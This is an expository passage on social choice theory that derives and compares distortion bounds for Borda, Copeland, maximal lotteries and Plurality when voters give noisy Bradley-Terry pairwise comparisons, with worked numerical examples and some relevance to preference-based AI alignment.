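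The upper bound is nearly exact when some people give x a little utility and y none, while the rest give y a utility of 1 and x none. The two groups of students fit this description, with x as the omission. The bounds are loose when everyone likes both alternatives. For example, if everyone gives both a utility of 0.9, the true win rate is ½, but at β = ln 99 the lemma shows only that it lies between 0 and 1.

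The ratio of the two slopes is

κ(β) = L/ℓ = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound gives U(y) ≤ κU(x). The bounds on Borda's distortion build on inequalities of this kind. In the student example, the two answers tie when the better one's average utility is about 2.30 times the other's, just under κ = 2.34.

| Chance of choosing the worst over the best | β | κ |
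|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 6.91 |

As β falls towards zero, κ approaches 1, because the part of the curve in use becomes almost straight. Noisier answers give a better guarantee because distortion is defined in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, so it does not depend on how many are needed in practice. With β = 0.1, even the largest possible difference in utility gives a choice probability of only 52.5%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes far more comparisons than distinguishing 99% from 50%.

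For large β, κ is close to β/2, so it grows without limit. In the limiting case, deterministic choice, the response curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a difference of zero, and a voter with a difference of one millionth has as much influence on a win rate as a voter with a difference of 1. The curve's average slope between differences of 0 and 1 is still ½ per unit of utility, but its slope at zero is infinite, so κ has no finite value and the method gives no bound.

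### The four-alternative profile with noise

The profile that made Borda's loss unbounded relied on this feature. Each voter's utilities were 1 − 3ε, 2ε, ε and 0 in rank order, and b was second on all three ballots. The figures below are an original calculation for this hypothetical profile, not results from the cited papers. They assume a large population split equally among the three types of voter, and a μ that weights all four alternatives equally.

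When ε = 0, each voter values only one alternative, and b is worthless to everyone. If b is compared with a at β = ln 99, the voters who favour a choose b with probability 0.01, and the other two types choose it with probability 0.5. The win rate of b is therefore (0.01 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 34%. By symmetry, b has the same win rate against c and d, so it comes last.

A small positive ε hardly changes this. At ε = 0.01, where the best alternative is about 16 times as good as b, b's win rate is still only 35%. The linearisation lemma, which uses only the averages U(b) = 0.02 and U(a) = 0.327, gives an upper bound of ½ + 1.149 × 0.02 − 0.49 × 0.327, or about 36%.

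For general ε, the win rate of b against each rival is

[σ(β(5ε − 1)) + σ(2βε) + σ(βε)]/3.

The three terms come from the voters who favour the rival, those who rank it last and those who rank it third. Since a, c and d have equal scores by symmetry, b wins the Borda count exactly when this win rate exceeds ½. All three terms increase with ε, so b loses when ε is below some threshold.

When β is large, the first term is close to zero near the threshold, which leaves σ(2βε) + σ(βε) = 3/2. Substituting v = e^(−βε) gives 3v³ + v² + v − 1 = 0, whose only positive root is v ≈ 0.469, so βε ≈ 0.756. Thus b wins only if ε exceeds roughly 0.76/β. The ratio of the best average utility to that of b is (1 − 2ε)/(6ε). This ratio falls as ε rises, so its largest value while b wins is at the threshold, where it is about 0.22β − 0.33.

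At β = ln 99 the first term is too large to ignore, and the full equation gives a threshold of about 0.116.

| β | ε above which b wins | Upper limit on the ratio when b wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.116 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.0076 | 21.7 |

At an error rate of 1%, b can win only when the best alternative is at most about 11% better. The loss in this profile is finite for any fixed β and becomes unbounded only as β goes to infinity and the comparisons become exact. The limit of 0.22β applies only to this profile, and other populations can lose more at the same β.

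## Upper bounds on Borda's distortion under random comparisons

Two results bound Borda's distortion under the Bradley-Terry model for every population. Gölz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the distortion is at most κ². In February 2026, Alipour and Goyal proved a bound of 2κ, which is lower when voters are fairly accurate. Neither bound depends on the number of alternatives, m. If voters choose their worst alternative over their best in 1% of comparisons between the two, the Borda winner provides at least 21% of the best available average utility. By contrast, with exact rankings and unit-sum utilities, even the best deterministic rule has a distortion of the order of m².

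Both proofs assume unlimited comparisons, so that every alternative's observed score equals its expected Borda score BC(x). Let W be the Borda winner and B the alternative with the highest average utility, and write U_W and U_B for their average utilities. U_μ is the average utility of an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution μ. The proofs rely on two facts about the winner:

- BC(W) ≥ BC(B), because W has the highest score of all.
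- BC(W) ≥ ½. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average score, weighted by μ, is exactly ½, and the highest score cannot be below the average.

### The κ² bound

The proof by Gölz and colleagues applies the linearisation lemma to both facts. As before, L and ℓ are the logistic curve's slope at zero and its average slope from 0 to β, and κ = L/ℓ. Averaging the lemma over all opponents gives an upper limit for the winner's score and a lower limit for the best alternative's:

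BC(W) − ½ ≤ β(L·U_W − ℓ·U_μ)

BC(B) − ½ ≥ β(ℓ·U_B − L·U_μ).

The rest is algebra.

1. Since BC(W) ≥ ½, the right-hand side of the upper limit cannot be negative. Therefore L·U_W ≥ ℓ·U_μ, or U_μ ≤ κU_W. The winner could not win half its comparisons if its opponents were, on average, more than κ times as good.
2. Since BC(W) ≥ BC(B), the upper limit for W is at least as large as the lower limit for B, so L·U_W − ℓ·U_μ ≥ ℓ·U_B − L·U_μ. Rearranging and dividing by ℓ gives U_B ≤ κU_W + (κ − 1)U_μ.
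3. Replacing U_μ in step 2 by its limit from step 1 gives U_B ≤ κU_W + (κ − 1)κU_W = κ²U_W.

Suppose the winner's average utility is 0.1 and β = ln 99, the value for a 1% error rate, so κ is about 2.34. Step 1 limits the opponents' average to 0.234. Step 2 then limits the best alternative's average to 0.234 + 1.34 × 0.234, or about 0.55, which is 5.5 times the winner's.

### The 2κ bound

Alipour and Goyal start from the same two facts but estimate the win rates differently. In effect, their algebra compares W and B with an imaginary alternative worth 0 to everyone. Let z(y) be this alternative's win rate against an opponent y. Three inequalities relate z(y) to the real win rates.

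The first inequality is p(W≻y) ≤ z(y) + βL·U_W. It holds because the probability of choosing an alternative rises by at most βL = β/4 per unit of utility.

The second inequality is p(B≻y) ≥ z(y) + βℓ(U_B − U(y)). Someone who likes B at least as much as y chooses B with probability at least ½ + βℓ(u(B) − u(y)), because the logistic curve is concave for positive differences and so lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. They would choose the worthless alternative over y at most half the time. For someone who prefers y, the term βℓ(u(B) − u(y)) is negative, and they still choose B over y at least as often as they would choose a worthless alternative. The inequality therefore holds for each person, and so it also holds on average over the population.

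The third is z(y) ≤ ½ − βℓ·U(y). By the same concavity argument, a person chooses y over a worthless alternative with probability at least ½ + βℓ·u(y).

The proof then considers how W fares against B directly.

1. Suppose W wins at least half of its comparisons with B. The linearisation lemma then gives U_B ≤ κU_W, which is already better than the claimed bound. With only two alternatives this is always the case.
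2. Suppose instead that W loses to B. Its total score is still at least as high as B's, so it must do at least as well as B against the remaining alternatives. It must also win at least half its comparisons with them, on average, to make up for its loss to B. Write ū for the average utility of these remaining alternatives, weighted by μ.
3. Average the inequalities for W and B over the remaining opponents. Both contain the same average of z(y), which cancels, leaving βL·U_W ≥ βℓ(U_B − ū), or κU_W ≥ U_B − ū.
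4. Because W wins at least half its comparisons with the remaining alternatives, the inequalities for W and for the worthless alternative give ½ ≤ ½ − βℓ·ū + βL·U_W, or κU_W ≥ ū.
5. Adding the results of steps 3 and 4 gives 2κU_W ≥ U_B.

Alipour and Goyal finish by treating the cases where ū is above and below half of U_B separately, and get the same bound. Their basic model uses full Plackett-Luce rankings, in which every opponent counts equally, but they note that the argument also works with unequal sampling weights.

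### Why the 2κ proof avoids squaring

Both proofs show that the opponents' average utility is at most κU_W. They differ in how much of that average they add when they compare W with B. Apart from which opponents enter the average, the inequalities are

κ² proof: U_B ≤ κU_W + (κ − 1) × (opponents' average)

2κ proof: U_B ≤ κU_W + (opponents' average).

The factor κ − 1 arises because the linearisation lemma treats the two scores separately. It subtracts ℓ times an opponent's utility from W's score and L times the same utility from B's. These terms don't cancel, and the gap between them grows with β. In the 2κ proof, W and B face the same opponents with the same benchmark, so the opponents' contributions to the benchmark cancel exactly.

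Suppose β = 10 and everyone values W at 0.01, B at 0.6 and their opponent at 0.5. The linearisation lemma shows only that W wins at most 27.5% of comparisons with this opponent, and its lower bound for B is −45%, which is uninformative. The worthless alternative would win 0.7%. Starting from that figure, the 2κ argument shows that W wins at most 3.2% and B at least 5.7%, which is enough to establish that B does better. These bounds are still crude, since B actually wins 73% and W about 0.7%.

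### How large the bounds are

| Chance of choosing the worst over the best | β | κ | κ² | 2κ | Share of the best average utility guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 | 85% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 | 2.75 | 53% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 | 21% |
| About 1 in 22,000 | 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 10% |

The last column uses whichever bound is lower. By an original calculation from the two formulas, κ² is lower when κ is below 2, or equivalently when β is below about 3.8 or the error rate is above about 2%. The newer bound, 2κ, is therefore an improvement only for more accurate voters. For them the improvement is large, because κ² grows like β²/4 and 2κ grows like β.

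The bound cannot be lowered much further at large β, because Gölz and colleagues also constructed populations in which Borda's distortion is close to β. As of October 2026, 2κ appears to be the best published upper bound for β above 3.8. Later work has concentrated on another rule, maximal lotteries, which draws the winner at random using probabilities computed from the pairwise margins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes its worst-case distortion as essentially the smallest possible for rules that use only anonymous Bradley-Terry comparisons. That distortion is κ, so Borda's guarantee is never more than twice as bad, and the two guarantees are nearly equal when β is small. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the optimal guarantee can hold at once for several overlapping groups of users, since a good average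 over the whole population may hide a poor one within a group.

### Why more accurate voters weaken the guarantee

The inequality p(W≻y) ≤ z(y) + βL·U_W explains why Borda's guarantee gets worse when people make fewer mistakes. When β = ln 99, an alternative with an average utility of 0.02 can have a win rate at most 0.023 above that of a worthless alternative. When β = 100, the limit is 0.5. Small utilities can therefore produce many wins if people reliably notice small differences, while strong preferences gain hardly any influence because people already report them almost without error.

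The noise helps only because it affects answers more when the two utilities are close. Suppose an analyst instead reversed a random tenth of all answers, regardless of the utilities. Every win rate p would become ½ + 0.8(p − ½), so all the Borda scores would shrink towards ½ in the same proportion and keep their order. This would reduce precision without protecting against a bad winner.

A larger β does no harm in some populations, such as those where everyone has the same utilities. The bounds describe the worst population, so they can be too pessimistic when something is known about the utilities. For instance, if nobody values any alternative above 0.5, doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. The utilities still lie between 0 and 1, so the theorems apply with the smaller β. If β was originally ln 99, the upper bound falls from 4.69 to about 1.98.

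### With a finite number of comparisons

In a real sample the observed scores differ from the expected ones, and an inferior alternative may win by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that after n people have answered, the winner's expected average utility is at least U_B/κ² minus an error term. Let d be the number of comparisons per person and μ_min the probability of drawing the least-sampled alternative. The main part of the error is of the order

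(1/β²) × √(log(mnβ) / (n · min(1, dμ_min²))),

and a further part shrinks faster as n grows.

The factor 1/β² is probably too favourable when β is large. The proof takes the winner's expected score to be at least ½, which is certain only with unlimited data. Suppose that every observed score is within ε of its expected value. The observed winner's expected score may then be as much as 2ε below B's, and as much as 2ε below ½. Carrying both errors through the algebra gives

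U_W ≥ U_B/D − 8ε/β,

where D can be either κ² or 2κ. This inequality is an original calculation. Alipour and Goyal state their own theorem only for the limit of infinitely many voters. For the 2κ version, it is simplest to count an alternative's comparison with itself as half a win, because the inequalities then hold with U_μ in place of ū and the proof needs no separate cases.

With β = ln 99, U_B = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.107 − 0.017, or about 0.09. The sampling error subtracts a fixed amount of utility, so if even the best alternative has a very low average utility, the right-hand side may be negative, and a finite sample then guarantees nothing.

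Rarely sampled alternatives slow convergence because their scores rest on few comparisons. If 10,000 people each make one comparison, an alternative drawn 10% of the time appears in about 2,000 comparisons, and its score has a standard error of about 0.011. An alternative drawn 1% of the time appears in about 200, with a standard error of up to 0.035. A poor alternative that is rarely drawn can therefore finish first by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of such alternatives grows.

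The bound by Gölz and colleagues requires more people than these standard errors do. With one comparison per person, if the rarest alternative becomes ten times rarer, keeping the bound's main error term the same requires about a hundred times as many people, whereas keeping the standard error the same requires only ten times as many. This is because their proof bounds the error for every pair separately, and the probability that two rare alternatives are compared is proportional to the product of their sampling probabilities. Asking each person more questions reduces the main error term only until d reaches 1/μ_min². Beyond that point, only adding people helps, since one person's answers may all reflect the same unusual tastes.

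A small β also slows convergence because it brings the scores close together. At β = 0.1, the deduction 8ε/β is 80ε. To keep it at 0.017, as in the example above, ε must be about 46 times smaller than at β = ln 99, which requires about 2,100 times as many comparisons.

### Comparing differences and judging by ratios

Alipour and Goyal object that voters in their own model respond to differences in utility, while distortion measures the outcome by a ratio. They call the resulting criterion "unstable" because an alternative that is clearly bad by the ratio can still receive a substantial share of the votes.

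Suppose everyone values one alternative at 0.01 and another at 0.1. The better one is ten times as good, but at β = ln 99 the worse one wins about 40% of comparisons. It would win just as often if the utilities were 0.81 and 0.9, although the better one would then be only 11% better. Win rates depend only on the difference between the utilities, so they cannot be used to determine where zero lies.

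The upper bounds offer some protection against an arbitrary choice of zero. Subtract from each person's utilities the value of the alternative that person likes least. Nobody's choices change and all utilities stay between 0 and 1, so the theorems still apply. If c is the population average of the amounts subtracted, then

U_B − c ≤ D(U_W − c).

This inequality is stronger than U_B ≤ D·U_W when c is above zero. With β = ln 99, U_B = 0.9 and c = 0.7, the weaker bound guarantees the winner an average utility of 0.19, while the stronger one guarantees 0.74. The inequality shows that the distortion bound still holds when each person's worst alternative is set to zero, which is the most demanding choice of zero that leaves no utility negative. The bound doesn't cover negative utilities, as in an election where a candidate would do real harm.

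Alipour and Goyal don't claim to answer the objection. They note that metric distortion avoids the mismatch if voters respond to the ratio of their distances from two alternatives, since multiplying every distance by the same number then changes neither the votes nor the distortion. But they cite the political scientist Donald Stokes, who argued in 1963 that spatial models do not fit real electorates. Gölz and colleagues add that a shared space restricts which tastes people can have. If one person values both x and y highly and another values x highly, the second person must also value y highly, which need not be true of real preferences. Alipour and Goyal leave open which measure would be better and suggest drawing on the criteria that political scientists and AI researchers use to evaluate voting rules.

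## Lower bounds: the welfare loss that remains

Unlimited data would remove the sampling error from Borda scores, but not all of the welfare loss. Populations with very different utilities can produce the same win rates, and they cannot be distinguished by collecting more data of the same kind. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that when each person answers only one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below κ. They also prove a higher lower bound for Borda, which comes close to the upper bound of 2κ when β is large.

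### Populations that produce the same data

Their general construction has one special alternative, a, and m − 1 others. A minority of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value a at 0 and each of the others at a small ε. Everyone is indifferent between any two of the others, so each of those wins half of their comparisons. When a faces one of the others, the minority nearly always choose a, and the majority choose it slightly less than half the time. If q is the minority's share of the population, a wins exactly half of these comparisons when

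q(σ(β) − ½) = (1 − q)(σ(βε) − ½).

The left side is what the minority add to a's win rate above one half, and the right side is what the majority take away.

Suppose that β = ln 99, ε = 0.1 and there are 11 alternatives. (The worked figures here and below are original calculations from the published formulas.) A member of the minority chooses alternative *a* 99% of the time, which is 0.49 above one half. A member of the majority chooses it 38.7% of the time, which is 0.113 below. These differences cancel when the minority is 18.7% of the population. The average utility of *a* is then 0.187, while that of each other alternative is 0.813 × 0.1 = 0.081. The average utility of *a* is therefore about 2.30 times that of any other alternative, yet comparisons between any two alternatives split evenly.

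The data would look the same if everyone were indifferent among all 11 alternatives, or if a different alternative were the special one. Under any rule, including a lottery, at least one alternative wins with probability at most 1/11, and that alternative may be the special one. In that case, the winner's expected average utility is at most (0.187 + 10 × 0.081)/11 = 0.091, so the distortion is at least 2.06.

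To find the limit, divide a's average utility by that of any other alternative, using the balance condition:

U(a)/U(other) = q/((1 − q)ε) = (σ(βε) − ½)/(ε(σ(β) − ½)).

As ε shrinks, σ(βε) − ½ approaches βε/4, and the ratio rises to κ = (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½). At β = ln 99, κ is 2.34. If the number of alternatives grows at the same time, the chance of electing alternative a by luck vanishes, and the distortion also approaches κ. With 101 alternatives and ε = 0.01, the distortion is 2.31.

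In both numerical examples, ε equals 1/(m − 1), so each person's utilities add up to 1. The limit of κ therefore also applies under the unit-sum convention. It does not depend on a favourable choice of zero either, because everyone's least-liked alternative has utility 0.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) also traces the problem to the curved response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave which answer, no estimator that minimises a loss summed over the data can reliably recover how much people differ in their preference between two alternatives.

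### Which rules the bound covers

With one comparison per person, the bound applies to every voting rule if m is large. With two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove it only for rules that choose a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m.

The proof for these rules changes the population slightly, so that the majority value the other alternatives at 0.101 instead of 0.1. Then a wins only 49.9% of its comparisons with each of them, which makes it the Condorcet loser, although its average utility is still 2.28 times theirs. In a large sample, Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, which is usually desirable but here rules out the best alternative. A similar change, which makes one of the others slightly better than the rest, extends the bound to rules that elect a Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

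Two alternatives are enough to prove a lower bound of κ on Borda's distortion. If alternative a loses narrowly to its only rival, Borda elects the rival, and the ratio can be arbitrarily close to κ. The upper bound for two alternatives is also κ, so Borda's distortion with two alternatives is exactly κ.

The condition on Condorcet losers excludes some rules, such as Random Dictator, which elects the first choice of a randomly drawn voter. Alipour and Goyal note that κ is therefore not a universal lower bound when voters submit full rankings, and they leave open what the best deterministic rule could achieve.

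### What several answers from one person could add

Several answers from the same person can help because they are correlated when people disagree. In the example with 11 alternatives, suppose each person compares the same pair twice, and the two answers are independent given the person's utilities. When the pair includes a, the two answers agree 61% of the time, because the minority almost always choose a and the majority choose the other alternative more often than not. When the pair excludes a, they agree only 50% of the time. A rule that used this agreement could identify alternative a even though every win rate is one half. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that the covariance between one annotator's repeated answers identifies persistent disagreement, which anonymous single answers cannot do.

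Finding the special alternative does not settle whether to elect it. In a mirrored population, the minority value a at 0 and everything else at 1, while the majority value a at 0.1 and everything else at 0. All win rates are again one half, and repeated answers about a again agree 61% of the time, but a is now the worst alternative, and each of the others is 2.30 times as good. Two independent answers per person have the same distribution in both populations. A rule that could face either population is safest electing a with probability ½, which gives a distortion of 1.39 in both.

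A third answer from each person distinguishes the original population from the mirrored one. In the original, a wins all three comparisons with a given rival for 22.9% of people and loses all three for 18.7%, which shows that a's supporters feel more strongly than its opponents do. In the mirrored population, the two percentages are swapped.

Aiyer and Shao turn this idea into a method for ranking alternatives by average utility. If a person chooses x over y with probability p, the Bradley-Terry model implies that

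u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …].

The term p³, for example, is the probability that x wins three independent comparisons. With d answers from each person, an analyst can estimate the first d terms without bias and average them over the population. The second term is half the first, since p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, so a second answer adds nothing, but a third one helps.

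The omitted terms shrink exponentially with d, so a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is enough to recover the ranking, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two alternatives. Aiyer and Shao prove that every method needs at least this order of repeats. A version that randomises the number of repeats needs only a constant number on average. These results assume that β is fixed, and the constants can be large when voters are accurate. At β = ln 99, stopping the series after 100 answers underestimates a utility difference of 1 by about 0.05.

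Such data are scarce. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. It contains 240,000 votes by 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and many of the votes concern different questions. The method also needs a person's repeated answers to be independent, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it adds no information. Borda would not benefit even from ideal data, because it uses only the win rates.

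### A worse case for Borda

The general construction applies equally to all rules, but Borda has a further weakness. A mediocre alternative can win by narrowly beating an opponent that appears in most of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues exploit this in a construction with three alternatives and three types of voter. The table gives one instance at β = ln 99.

| Type of voter | Share of population | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
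|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer b, also like a | 18.7% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly prefer a | 14.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slightly prefer c | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Average utility | | 0.251 | 0.187 | 0.085 |

The best alternative, a, is 2.97 times as good as c. It ties with b, and it beats c in 57.2% of their comparisons. Alternative c beats b in 50.4% of theirs.

If all three alternatives are equally likely to appear, a wins with a Borda score of 52.4%. If μ instead draws b 96% of the time and a and c 2% each, almost every comparison involving a or c is against b, so c's small lead over b matters more than its clear defeat by a. Borda then elects c with a score of 50.20%, compared with 50.14% for a and 49.99% for b.

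The loss exceeds κ because the curved response favors the worse alternative in two comparisons. Much as in the general construction, b loses to c even though b's average utility is more than twice c's. Between a and b, the first type of voter prefers b by 0.43 and chooses it 88% of the time, while the second type prefers a by a full unit and chooses it 99% of the time. A moderate preference produces nearly as many wins as a strong one, so a only ties with b even though a's average utility is a third higher.

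To state the general bound, let γ be the first type's preference for b over a, which is 0.43 in the table. Let the third type's utility for c approach zero, with c kept just ahead of b. Measured in units of c's average utility, the share of the first type approaches κ, and each of them values a at 1 − γ. The second type must be just numerous enough to make a tie with b, so their share is (σ(βγ) − ½)/(σ(β) − ½) times that of the first, and each of them values a at 1. Adding the two contributions gives a lower bound on Borda's distortion of

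κ × [1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − ½)/(σ(β) − ½)].

The factor in brackets is 1 at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and strictly concave in between, so every intermediate γ gives a bound above κ. Maximal lotteries have distortion exactly κ. Therefore, at least when the sampling distribution can be uneven, Borda has strictly higher distortion than maximal lotteries for every positive β.

The best choice of γ is the one at which the logistic curve's slope at βγ equals its average slope from 0 to β. At β = ln 99 this gives γ ≈ 0.431 and a factor of about 1.342, so Borda's distortion is at least 2.344 × 1.342, or about 3.15. For large β, the best γ is close to ln(2β)/β, which tends to zero. The factor then tends to 2, and the bound is approximately

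β − ½ ln(2β) − ½.

Divided by β, this approaches 1, which is what Gölz and colleagues mean by a lower bound of (1 − o(1))β.

### Copies in place of uneven sampling

An ordinary Borda election gives every opponent equal weight, but Alipour and Goyal explain that identical copies can reproduce the uneven weights of an example in which b appears 96% of the time. Replacing b with 48 alternatives that each person values exactly as they valued b gives 50 alternatives, including a and c, each with a weight of 2%.

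The copies have the same total weight as the original b, and each has the same win rates against a and c, so the scores of a and c are unchanged. Two copies split their comparisons evenly, so each copy keeps b's score, and c still wins. In this example c needs at least 40 copies of b to win. As the ratio approaches the bound, b's share of the weight must approach 1, so the number of copies grows without limit. The construction shows that no guarantee below the bound can hold for every m, but it doesn't determine Borda's distortion with equal weights and few alternatives.

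Public elections rarely have 48 interchangeable candidates, but exact copies are more plausible when the alternatives are answers written by a language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a sample of such answers often contains many paraphrases of the same content, and that the number of paraphrases reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences.

### The gap between the bounds

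The table compares the limit for all rules with the bounds for Borda. The upper bound is the lower of κ² and 2κ.

| β | κ | Lower bound for Borda | Upper bound for Borda | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| 3.8 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 | 1.56 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 4.69 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
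| 100 | 50.0 | 96.9 | 100 | 1.03 |

The relative gap between the upper and lower bounds is widest near β = 3.8, where the two upper bounds cross. At an error rate of 1%, the share of the best available average utility that Borda guarantees is between 21% and 32%. For large β, the ratio of the upper and lower bounds tends to 1, but their difference grows slowly, like ½ ln(2β) + ½.

The proof of the 2κ bound adds two smaller bounds, one on the opponents' average utility and one on the best alternative's lead over the opponents. Each is κ times the winner's average utility. In the limit of the three-type population, b reaches the first bound exactly. At β = ln 99, the second would allow a to exceed b by 2.34 times c's average utility, but the actual difference is only 0.80 times. Closing the gap between the lower and upper bounds requires either a population in which the best alternative has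 a larger lead or a proof that no such population exists.

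## Borda against other voting rules and other random models

For large β, Borda's distortion can be about twice κ, the limit for most rules based on pairwise comparisons. Maximal lotteries attain exactly κ because they compare the winner with each rival separately rather than with an average opponent.

### Maximal lotteries

The rule chooses a winner using a game between two players. Each player picks an alternative without knowing the other's pick, and may pick at random with any probabilities. If the first picks x and the second picks y, the first player's payoff is the margin p(x≻y) − p(y≻x), and the second player's payoff is the negative of that margin. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over the alternatives that makes a player's worst expected payoff as high as possible, and the rule draws the winner from it.

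The game is symmetric, so neither player can secure an advantage, and an optimal lottery has an expected payoff of at least zero against every alternative. This means it wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons with each of them. The lottery always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If three alternatives beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each wins with probability 1/3.

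The proof of the κ bound by Gölz and colleagues uses the linearisation lemma once. Let U_π be the expected average utility of the lottery's winner and U_B that of the best alternative.

1. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best alternative.
2. The lemma gives an upper limit on the win rate of each alternative in the lottery against the best one. These limits are linear in average utility, so averaging them over the lottery gives ½ ≤ ½ + β(L·U_π − ℓ·U_B).
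3. Therefore L·U_π ≥ ℓ·U_B, or U_B ≤ κU_π.

A Borda winner only has to do well against the average opponent, which may be much worse than the best alternative, so the bounds proved for Borda include a second factor or a second term. Maximal lotteries do not depend on how often each pair appears, provided that every pair appears often enough to estimate its margin.

The three-type population from the lower bound for Borda illustrates the difference. With β = ln 99, and half a percentage point of the voters moved from the type that strongly prefers a to the type that slightly prefers c, the average utilities are 0.247 for a, 0.187 for b and 0.085 for c. (The worked figures here and below are original calculations.) Alternative a wins 56.9% of its comparisons with c, c wins 50.4% against b, and b wins 50.2% against a. These results form a cycle, so the lottery gives each alternative a probability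 proportional to the margin between the other two: 92% for b, 5% for a and 3% for c. The best alternative, a, has 1.32 times the lottery's expected utility, well below the limit of 2.34. As before, Borda elects a under equal sampling and c when nearly all comparisons involve b.

### Copeland

Copeland's rule counts majority victories, and in the same population each alternative has one, so a tie-break determines the winner. If it favours c, the winner is 2.91 times worse than a, even though c gets its only victory by less than a percentage point and loses to a by much more.

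Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland's distortion is at most 2κ, the same bound as Borda's. Let W be the Copeland winner and B the best alternative. If W beats B, the lemma gives U_B ≤ κU_W. If W loses to B, it must beat some alternative Y that beats B, since otherwise B would have more victories than W. They then reuse the 2κ argument for Borda, with Y in place of the average opponent, because applying the lemma to each victory in turn would give κ² instead. Because W beats Y and B does not, comparing both with a worthless alternative gives κU_W ≥ U_B − U_Y. The lemma gives κU_W ≥ U_Y because W beats Y, and adding the two inequalities gives 2κU_W ≥ U_B.

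Alipour and Goyal also show that for any ε > 0, Copeland's distortion is at least (1 − ε)β once β is large enough. Their population has the same three types as the example above, with c's utility close to zero and the contests c–b and b–a almost even. Because a always beats c in this construction, the lower bound for Borda also holds for Copeland at every β, and is about 3.15 at β = ln 99. Copeland's distortion can be this high with only three alternatives, whereas Borda's requires uneven sampling or many copies of b.

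The worst-case results therefore give little reason to prefer either rule. Alipour and Goyal connect these results to a long dispute between Donald Saari, who defended Borda for rewarding broad support, and Mathias Risse, who defended Copeland's reliance on majorities.

### Deterministic rules with rounded margins

Maximal lotteries do better than both rules, but they may elect different winners from the same data. Alipour and Goyal prove that no deterministic rule can match them if it uses only margins rounded to a fixed precision. Every such rule has a distortion of at least (5/8 − ε)β for large β, while κ is close to β/2.

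The proof again uses three alternatives in a cycle. Alipour and Goyal choose the shares of the three types so that the three winning margins are small, nearly equal, and round to the same number. The rounded data are then the same no matter which alternative is in which position. The rule must name a winner, and in one of the three arrangements that winner is the poor alternative. As the common margin shrinks, the ratio of the best alternative's average utility to the poor one's approaches 10/16 of β.

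Copeland belongs to this class because it needs only the sign of each margin. Borda with exact scores is outside the class, since two elections with the same rounded margins can have different Borda winners. A version of Borda that first rounds every margin would belong. Excluding exact Borda matters little because its lower bound is close to β, but the theorem leaves open whether some deterministic rule that uses exact margins could have distortion below 5/8 of β. The theorem requires a larger β when the rounding is finer.

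### Plurality

Rules that rely mainly on first-place votes do worse under random choice. They need Plackett-Luce rankings, or at least first choices, because pairwise comparisons alone do not determine whom a voter ranks first.

Plurality suffers from the spoiler effect. Alipour and Goyal consider an alternative w with m − 1 identical rivals. A small group values w at 1 and the rivals at 0, and all other voters do the reverse. The rivals split the majority's first places, so w can win with slightly more than 1/m of all first places. With 100 alternatives and β = ln 99, w's supporters rank it first half the time, because its strength of 99 equals the combined strength of its 99 rivals. If these supporters make up 2.1% of the electorate, w wins, although each rival has about 47 times its total value to voters. Neither Borda nor Copeland would elect w, because it loses 97% of its comparisons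 with every rival.

The general lower bound on Plurality's distortion is about min(e^β, m)/2 − 1. The bound stops growing with m once m exceeds e^β, because even w's supporters then rarely rank it first. Alipour and Goyal's upper bound is the smaller of e^(2β)/β and me^β/(ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1. For the 100 alternatives above, Plurality's distortion is therefore between 48 and about 1,500, so it is known much less precisely than Borda's.

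Borda can have lower distortion than Plurality even under the unit-sum convention, on which Plurality's good classic result depends. The majority in the example above violates that convention by valuing 99 alternatives at 1 each, but a different population satisfies it. Again take 100 alternatives and β = ln 99, and let 1.15% of voters value only w. Everyone else values one alternative, b, at 0.1, divides the remaining 0.9 equally among the other 98, and gives w nothing. Each voter's utilities now add up to 1. Plurality elects w with 1.52% of first places to b's 1.50%, although b is 8.6 times as good. Borda's distortion at this β is at most 4.69.

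### Random Dictator and Plurality Veto

The distortion of Random Dictator, which elects a random voter's first choice, grows in proportion to m. In Alipour and Goyal's example, every voter values a compromise alternative at 1 − ε, and each of m − 1 equal groups has a different favourite worth 1. When β is very large, hardly any voter ranks the compromise first, so the rule almost always elects an alternative that only one group likes. The distortion approaches (1 − ε)(m − 1) only in the limit of large β.

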